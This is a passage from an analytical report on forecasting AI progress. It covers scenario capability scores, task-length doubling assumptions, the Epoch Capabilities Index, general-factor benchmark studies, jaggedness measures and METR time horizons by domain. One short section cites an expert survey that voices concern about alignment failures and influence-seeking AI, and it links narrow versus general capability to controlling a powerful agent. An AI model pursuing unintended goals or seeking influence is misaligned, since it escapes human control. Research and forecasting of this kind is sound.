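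A day here means 24 hours of work and a month means about 730, so a 24-day software task represents more than 570 hours of human work, or over three months at 40 hours a week. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they doubt that task length is a useful measure beyond that.

The rows do not correspond to the nine indicators, and none measures social interaction, creativity or memory. Even the robot arm row is weak evidence of progress in robotics. In Progress Slows, its task length rises from under 2 minutes to an hour, but the score for physical manipulation stays at 2 because AI still struggles to transfer skills from simulation to real surroundings.

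The annex also departs from the assumption of the main scenarios. A slowdown that lengthens each doubling slows fast-improving domains most, because they go through more doublings. Suppose computer use and driving both start from the lengths in the table on the same day. At steady rates, AI can complete three-hour computer tasks after about 27 months and drive for six hours without intervention after about 39. Making each doubling take 30% longer than the last is a single change, but it alters the relative rates and reverses the order, with driving reaching its milestone after about 45 months and computer use after about 63.

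With r at 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first, or 70 months for software and 25 for science questions. The table leaves out the absurd task lengths this implies because it caps them at one month. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% figure is relatively arbitrary. They calculate that Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

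The software figure for Progress Stalls was already out of date when the paper appeared. The table gives 4 hours for mid-2030, rounded down from twice the starting figure of 137 minutes, which is just over four and a half hours. METR's estimate for February 2026, reported by the UK Government Office for Science, was 12 hours. The 137-minute and 12-hour figures are both METR estimates for software tasks at a 50% success rate. The paper's text gives GPT-5's starting figure as 217 minutes, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, likewise puts the best systems at just over two hours. Even 217 minutes doubled is only about seven hours, so neither the higher starting figure nor a modest change in METR's tasks would close the gap with the 12-hour estimate. Progress could still stall, but the plateau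 for software would have to be well above the one in the scenario.

### High narrow and high general capability

Nine scores don't show whether one system has all the abilities or many systems have a few each. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022; published in *Futures* in 2023) distinguishes these cases in its framework for building AI scenarios. One dimension of the framework combines capability with generality and has four settings. At "low", AI remains about as capable and general as it was when the framework was designed. At "moderate", it can transfer skills across several fields. At "high narrow", AI systems are human-level or superhuman at most tasks, but each works only in its own domain. At "high general", a single system is as capable as people in every domain.

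AI that is highly capable only in narrow domains can still be powerful. A company could use one superhuman system to design chips, another to write contracts and a third to plan deliveries, and together they might perform most of the tasks of a general system. But no system could pursue a plan across all three fields by itself, so people or other software would have to coordinate them. This difference is directly relevant to control, and an average capability score would not show it.

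Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of different conditions. The experts were more uncertain about the scenario with a powerful AI agent and more confident in environments with many agents. They also expressed increased concern about alignment failures, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend, and about systems that seek influence.

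The framework treats the speed of takeoff as a separate dimension. A scenario can therefore combine high narrow capability with rapid progress, which the Centre for Future Generations' choice between fast and gradual does not allow. The separation is imperfect because the definition of high general capability includes AI that can improve itself repeatedly and become superintelligent, which already suggests a fast takeoff. The setting for high narrow capability also leaves open which domains come first, so it is probably better suited to studying whether people can control one powerful agent than whether programmers or drivers lose work sooner.

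Even scenarios that distinguish narrow from general AI can end up ranked on a single scale. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, offered five scenarios ranging from roughly a collection of narrow AI services to something close to AGI. Respondents expected the narrow scenarios earliest and were least uncertain about them, and the survey treats the five as levels. That makes sense if general systems grow out of narrow ones, but it leaves out the possibility that a general system arrives before specialised AI has mastered robotics.

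### What the extra detail costs

Scenarios that track capabilities separately take a lot of space to describe and still cover very few of the possible combinations. The OECD's four scenarios and eight variants contain 108 scores for 2030 and 28 task lengths, in a paper of more than 60 pages before the references. If no ability falls below its 2024 level or rises above level 5, the nine scales allow 82,944 combinations. The paper describes 11 of them, plus the Superintelligence variant, which goes beyond the top of the scales.

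Much of this detail is lost when others use the scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the four main scenarios, which the OECD developed in collaboration with it, but leaves out the indicator scores and all eight variants. Its summary compares AI to useful assistants if progress slows, expert collaborators if it continues and human-level remote workers if it accelerates. These descriptions come close to a single scale of capability. The historical analogies (aircraft speed, antibiotic discovery, computer chips and DNA sequencing) also each follow a single curve. The report mentions that robots lag, and elsewhere it describes AI as jagged, but a policymaker who reads only the scenarios will not come across Digital-Only AI or Simple Robots.

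Length would be easier to justify if evidence supported every score. According to the same review, projections outside software engineering are scarce, and researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. A table of nine scores can look better informed than a single score even when most of the extra scores are educated guesses.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar dispute about AI 2027, a detailed scenario that also rates AI's skills separately. Defenders of AI 2027 argue that intermediate steps force critics to identify the one they find implausible, while sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can lead to an implausible whole. Both arguments apply to the OECD's profiles. Anyone who doubts the 4 for metacognition can challenge that score directly, which would be impossible if the scenario were described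 only as "fast progress". But if each of nine scores had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole profile would have only a 13% chance. The true figure would probably be higher, because abilities such as memory and problem solving tend to rise or fall together.

A shorter report could keep one main pace of progress and add only the variants that would change a decision. For a ministry planning retraining, Simple Robots and Digital-Only AI might be enough.

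## Whether benchmark scores support a single measure of capability

Using one main pace of progress in a scenario makes sense only if AI's abilities tend to improve together. Benchmark scores are the best evidence on this. Results from hundreds of AI models on dozens of tests show that a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, and a single number can summarise much of the difference between models. How far that helps a scenario author depends on why the scores move together and on which abilities nobody has tested.

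### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark can separate models only for a short time, because weak models all score near 0% on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking tests through models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41.

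The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumes that

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is at 162, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

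Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the formula with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
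| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

For example, a model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty. Multiplying that gap by WeirdML's slope gives 0.368, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)) is 0.59.

The index is a gradual version of the thresholds in Moravec's flood. As capability rises, AI reaches 20% on WeirdML before ARC-AGI, but it reaches 80% on ARC-AGI first. The order in which AI passes the tests therefore depends on the pass marks, but it is fixed once those are chosen.

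A single capability number can hide uneven performance. If a model scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, the first score implies a capability of 140 and the second implies 150. A simple least-squares fit would give about 148, which predicts 55% on WeirdML, which is too high, and 63% on ARC-AGI, which is too low. The index would describe a fairly strong model, and the unevenness would appear only in the errors. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves more generally that when benchmark scores depend on more than one ability, two systems can have identical totals but different strengths.

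### Evidence that scores rise together

The index predicts benchmark scores well, which it would not do if real models were usually that uneven. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores, which means that one number per model accounted for about 71% of the variation. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the figure was 0.81. Both figures are inflated because the formula was fitted to these same scores. A better test is whether the index predicts METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the remaining models, the line achieved an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark.

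Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and kept only those where every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. If coding skill were largely unrelated to mathematical skill, the correlation between categories should be far lower than 0.68.

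Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive and most are similar in size, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. This is the general capability factor, the statistical dimension along which scores on many benchmarks rise together. The second component accounts for barely more variance than one from random data of the same shape, and the others look like noise.

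### Why some studies find 90% and others half

Several studies report a much larger first dimension. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

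The number of benchmarks explains only a little of this. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

r + (1 − r)/K

With a correlation of 0.7, the share is 76% for five benchmarks and 71% for forty. Adding benchmarks lowers the share slightly, but a drop from 90% to 50% requires lower correlations.

The choice of tests probably matters most. Krakauer's five tests all use written questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's collection also has models operate a computer, interpret video and build factories in the game Factorio, and a model can be good at exam questions without being good at those tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of only 0.56 among 27 tasks and needed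 three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a very strong general factor but warned that similarities between tests had probably inflated it. None of its 12 tests covered spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence testing.

Krakauer's models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Across such a wide range, almost any two tests will put the same models ahead. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its table by averaging the scores of the five most similar models, which could raise or lower the share of variance it reports. Zhu also reports that the leading factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance, which excludes variance specific to a single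 benchmark. That figure isn't comparable with Epoch AI's half, which is a share of all the variance.

The 90% figure describes a particular set of tests and models, and someone could raise or lower it by changing either. A scenario author should therefore not read it as "capability is 90% general".

### The shared trend over time

Among children aged three to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Release date has the same effect on AI benchmark scores, because newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. The capability score in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. That analysis leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in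 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can subtract the trend by measuring how much better or worse each model does than expected from its release date. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the leading factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a large date effect. The general factor is therefore smaller after this adjustment but still dominant, and among models of the same age, those that are better at coding still tend to be better at science.

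That could still reflect resources, since a company that spends more on one model than its rivals do may improve every score at once, whatever the relationship between the underlying skills. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. A statistical model that treats size separately removed that factor and predicted unseen tests better than models based on scaling laws alone. Kearns used a leaderboard of models with published sizes. Developers of the leading models mostly keep sizes secret, so the analysis is hard to repeat on the models for which it would matter most.

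However, removing the trend is not obviously right for scenarios. The trend includes real progress, as Zhu points out, and a scenario is about progress over time. A scenario author wants to know whether coding, science and other abilities will keep rising together, and the unadjusted history is more relevant to that question than a comparison of models from the same month. But there has been only one history. Two abilities that both improved between 2023 and 2026 will be correlated even if they improved for unrelated reasons and could easily have improved at different rates under different spending decisions. A sample of 19 or 757 models from that period therefore provides fewer independent trials than the number of models suggests.

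### Missing scores and missing abilities

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. The original version of the index used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Zhu began with 548 configurations, but only 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks. These were mostly models that someone had thought worth testing on expensive simulations of professional work. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

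The abilities that benchmarks leave out are a more serious problem for scenarios. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's component analysis involves a physical robot, and none measures whether AI changes people's minds. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. The sample of models is also narrow, because an AI system has to take several of these tests to receive an index value. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, and a warehouse robot's control system would get no score. The correlations therefore support assuming a single pace of progress for the written and on-screen work of general-purpose models. They provide almost no evidence about whether robotics or persuasion keeps that pace, though these are two of the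 tracks that scenario authors most often want to separate.

Even among the abilities that benchmarks cover, AI can be much better at some than at others despite a strong general factor. Correlations don't measure levels, so two abilities can improve together while one stays far ahead. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. The index predicts this sort of gap. The general factor therefore supports scenarios in which abilities have different levels and rates of improvement but all depend on one underlying measure of progress.

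Zhu found signs that a single measure of capability misses a little useful information. Four of the 12 benchmarks were economic ones, meant to represent paid professional work and multi-step use of software tools. Standard tests of dimensionality retained only one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. Zhu then hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. With the linear methods that predicted best, several factors gave better predictions than a single general factor, both for the economic benchmarks and for the other eight. The improvement was modest, and with methods based on decision trees the single factor did better. Still, the linear results suggest that a factor too small to pass the standard tests can carry useful information.

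Krakauer sees the general factor weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. If the trend is real, models are specialising, and a single capability level would describe each new generation less accurately. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. The tests were also old, so the strongest models scored close to full marks, where small differences are mostly noise.

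### Claudiness, and two explanations for the general factor

The borderline component in Epoch AI's analysis has large positive weights for tests in which AI operates a computer, does simulated office work or plays Factorio. Its weights are negative for video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague of the analyst recognised this list as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness".

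Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The pattern matches what people generally thought Anthropic's priorities were at the time. These results describe models from 2024 and 2025, and later generations may well have different specialities.

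Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why the general factor exists. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and improving one doesn't improve the others, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. AI has at times resembled each. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo resembled the contingent world, since it was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, AI looked more like the deep world, as language models trained just to predict the next word in web text overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

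If a single underlying capability drives progress in every domain, a set of scenarios needs to vary little more than the pace of progress, because a slowdown would affect all domains. A company that trained a model to be better at programming would also make it better at chemistry, even unintentionally, so a ban on training AI for chemistry would achieve little.

In the contingent world, the order in which capabilities arrive depends on who funds what. A government that funds cyber operations could get superhuman hacking years before anyone has a reliable medical assistant. As long as investment keeps growing, developers can afford to improve everything at once, and progress looks general. If investment falls, they have to choose, and progress becomes uneven across domains. Scenarios for this world could reasonably use a single capability level while investment grows and separate tracks for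 different domains when it falls.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have a deep general ability or their broad capability is contingent on training in many separate fields. Epoch AI regards the "Claudiness" component of the scores as a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This support is weak because the component is borderline and a deep general ability could exist alongside a few acquired specialities. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent explanation, but it would make sense too if training in one field helped in many others.

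A better test would use a benchmark that measures an unusual skill with questions no model has seen. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world, because developers would not have trained models for that skill. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. It also notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, which biases the sample towards exceptions. An experiment could avoid both problems by training copies of one model on different fields and measuring how much each copy improved in the fields it wasn't trained on.

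### Human test-takers and the four-axis model

The comparisons so far have been between AI models, but scenario milestones usually compare AI with people, as in "AI outperforms experts". A scale that works for models can fail when people are added to it. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The index's formula gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot put a person ahead on puzzles and a model ahead on science.

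Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but it scales them to match the general index. They can therefore show that one model is relatively strong at mathematics, but not how AI in general compares with people.

In September 2026, a group of researchers extended the index to four axes and included human test-takers. They represented people by nine tiers, ranging from the average person to committees of experts, and gave every model and tier four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which express how much it depends on each ability. If θ_mk is test-taker m's ability on axis k, a_bk the benchmark's weight on that axis, d_b its difficulty and g_b the score from pure guessing, then

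expected score = g_b + (1 − g_b) / (1 + e^(−(Σ_k a_bk θ_mk − d_b)))

A person can now beat a model on puzzles but lose to it on science. The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but the computation did not converge on a solution.

They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on each most purely, and projected the recent trend on three of them.

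| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models around September 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Above the average person, near a skilled generalist | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, chemistry, biology, FrontierMath | Above every human tier, with a probability of 85 to 95% | Already past |
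| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance jobs | About level with a skilled generalist | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes | Nobody has tested them | None |

In the four-axis model, AI reaches "expert level" at different times in different domains, which is the most useful result for a scenario author. The model puts that point some time ago for science and in 2027 for puzzles. It also predicted withheld scores from the remaining ones much better than a single index did.

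The axis labels suggest broader abilities than the tests measure. Every model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on the scientific axis, including models that nobody thought could run a laboratory. The researchers attribute this to the tests, which reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. People score higher than models on the legacy axis, but only because the models compared there date from mid-2024 or earlier. No axis covers robotics or persuasion.

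The data are also thin. Scores fill only 6% of the table, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Different runs of the calculation produced different axes, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. One is that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The other is that higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones at every skill, so a domain expert can't be worse at puzzles than a skilled generalist. This second assumption rules out some of the unevenness in people's skills, even though the model is meant to measure unevenness. With three axes, the runs still gave different results, so four axes were chosen partly because they made the calculation stable.

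Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those runs, AI is about to overtake every human tier at agentic work but is still worse than the average person at puzzles. The frontier models' scores hardly differ between the two groups of runs, but the estimated human levels do, because the agentic human baselines are based on only a few measurements. A planner could reasonably use the model to reject a single date for human-level AI. But the dates in the table are much less reliable than their precision suggests, and more testing of people would improve them faster than more testing of AI.

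### Whether a capability point has a constant size

A one-dimensional ranking would still not show how far apart the models are. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Without equal units, claims that progress is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, have no clear meaning.

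The S-shaped curve determines the distances between capability levels in the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different distances. The essay compares this with IQ, where psychologists fit scores to a bell curve by convention, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of the method.

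The apparent size of a capability gain can depend heavily on the units used to measure it. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the ECI rose from 150 to 155, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719 over the same step. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade would have added more than all earlier progress combined. Yet the two measures broadly agree about which models are better, since the ECI closely follows the logarithm of the time horizon. Progress looks steady on the ECI and explosive on the time horizon mostly because their scales differ.

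Epoch AI views its scale more favourably. It holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but accepts that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The essay argues that this equality still comes from the choice of curve. Time horizons use a fixed unit, the hour, but how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired to do the same tasks. The essay also suggests that completion times in general rise exponentially with difficulty. If so, the exponential curve for AI time horizons may partly reflect how people slow down on hard problems.

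The essay concedes that the rankings mostly hold and that a different curve would change the fine detail of the index more than its broad shape. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a list that numbers the models from worst to best.

The disagreement matters most when judging whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' earlier analysis found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, although their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. According to the essay, the faster rise could also come from newer benchmarks, which concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, and separate models more sharply than older ones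 do. The formula is meant to adjust for sharper tests, but it can do so correctly only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in a subset of mathematics tests, in time horizons and in WeirdML, and found it in the first two. The essay argues that the acceleration in time horizons may come from METR's task collection, which also joins easy tests to sharper, harder ones at about the point where progress appears to speed up. It adds that WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. The essay calls this explanation far from conclusive, and the arrival of reasoning models remains a plausible cause of a real acceleration.

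The objection matters only for scenarios that compare the sizes of capability gains. Stretching part of the scale moves the capability level and the milestones together, so it doesn't change when or in what order AI reaches them. A scenario in which AI can do a month-long software project by 2028 is therefore unaffected. The objection does apply to a scenario in which "progress halves", and to any reading of the UK's capability scores that treats the step from 1 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 5.

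## How far apart the domains are

A scenario author who tracks AI progress separately in each domain has to decide how far coding is ahead of robotics and whether the lead will grow. Researchers have measured such gaps in two ways. One is the distance between an AI system's best and worst results, in human standard deviations. The other compares the length of the tasks AI can finish in each field, in hours of human work.

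### Jaggedness as a single number

Morris and colleagues take the score z_i defined earlier, which is how many human standard deviations a system is above or below the human average on task i, and limit it to a range from −C to C:

z′_i = max(−C, min(C, z_i))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores, where z̄′ is their mean and N is the number of tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′_i − z̄′)² ]

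With C set to 3, the value they suggest, J lies between 0 and 3. They calculated J for two Google models on two tests, AIME (a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high-school students) and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles).

| | AIME score | Clipped score | ARC-AGI score | Clipped score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
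| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two clipped scores. It fell because Gemini gained about 1.5 standard deviations on puzzles and only 0.3 on mathematics.

Part of that fall comes from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so the mathematics score had little room to pull further ahead. A perfect score on the puzzles is only 1.57 above. A model with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47, even though neither test could reveal a weakness in it.

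Clipping hides much larger differences. If a future system were 4 standard deviations better than people at negotiation and 40 better at coding, both scores would be clipped to 3 and the index would be 0, the value for a perfectly smooth system. Any system above the limit on every task also scores 0, so the index is least informative about the superhuman systems in a scenario like Take-Off.

Morris and colleagues call the ceiling somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the human 99th or 99.9th percentile, which would put it at 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but it would still hide differences above it. They also mention a version that uses medians, which resists outliers but can miss a spike entirely. If a system matches people on four tasks and is 40 standard deviations ahead on a fifth, its median absolute deviation is zero.

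The index depends as much on the list of tasks as on the formula. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were scored on nine mathematics tests like the AIME and one puzzle test, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as its successor's. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline consists of students good enough to sit the AIME, so the model's lead over ordinary adults would be far larger.

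A profile avoids some of these problems by keeping the scores separate. The ADeLe Team, which published its method in *Nature* in 2026, defines 18 capabilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. It rates how much of each capability a task demands and looks for the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. The team matched the profiles of 15 models to the demands of unfamiliar tasks and predicted success and failure with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

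The team also points out that statistical studies looking for a general capability factor can detect a capability only if models differ in it. If every model of a generation lacks some ability, it doesn't show up in the analysis, however much a person would need it to do the same job. The first version of ADeLe dates from March 2025, before much more powerful models and agents appeared, and it has no scales for robots.

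### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, because someone can always write a longer task. To estimate one, METR has skilled professionals attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope, the chance of success is

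p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

When a task's length t equals the model's horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. The average slope is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8 hours. If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

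A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI has about even odds across such tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task, even within the same field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

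*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) compares fields using nine existing benchmarks with published AI scores and measured or estimated completion times for humans. Science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

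Ratios like these are easier to use in a scenario when converted to delays. Closing a 50-fold gap takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings, which is nearly two years at four months per doubling. This matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the lag. The developers of one of the two computer-use benchmarks traced 75% of failures to them, though they might not explain the poor results on the other.

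In some fields, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this mostly reflects the fact that a question about a long video can be as simple as one about a short clip. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. Its benchmarks also include little management or nursing work, though these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

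### Coding

The software figures have risen a lot since then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) revisited a January forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

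METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress is near the top of the range Cotra thought likely.

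In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models work unaided for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score as of July was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Rebuilding a program suits AI well because every part of the copy can be tested against the original.

Results from everyday work look much weaker. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it published a second report under the same title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on where its agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed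 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. All of these tasks are AI research, and most scenarios would put them on one track.

If agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably near that range. A working week is ten to twenty times longer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80% reliability. By Naam's reconstruction, the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

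Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet in real work. If a fifth of the requests in an office are too vague or impossible, no worker can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Even so, a factor of ten or more between tidy and untidy work is plausible. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

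A single coding track therefore hides a gap about as large as some of the gaps between domains. A scenario in which AI can do a month-long software project should make clear whether the requirements are fully specified at the start or the client keeps changing them.

### Mathematics and science

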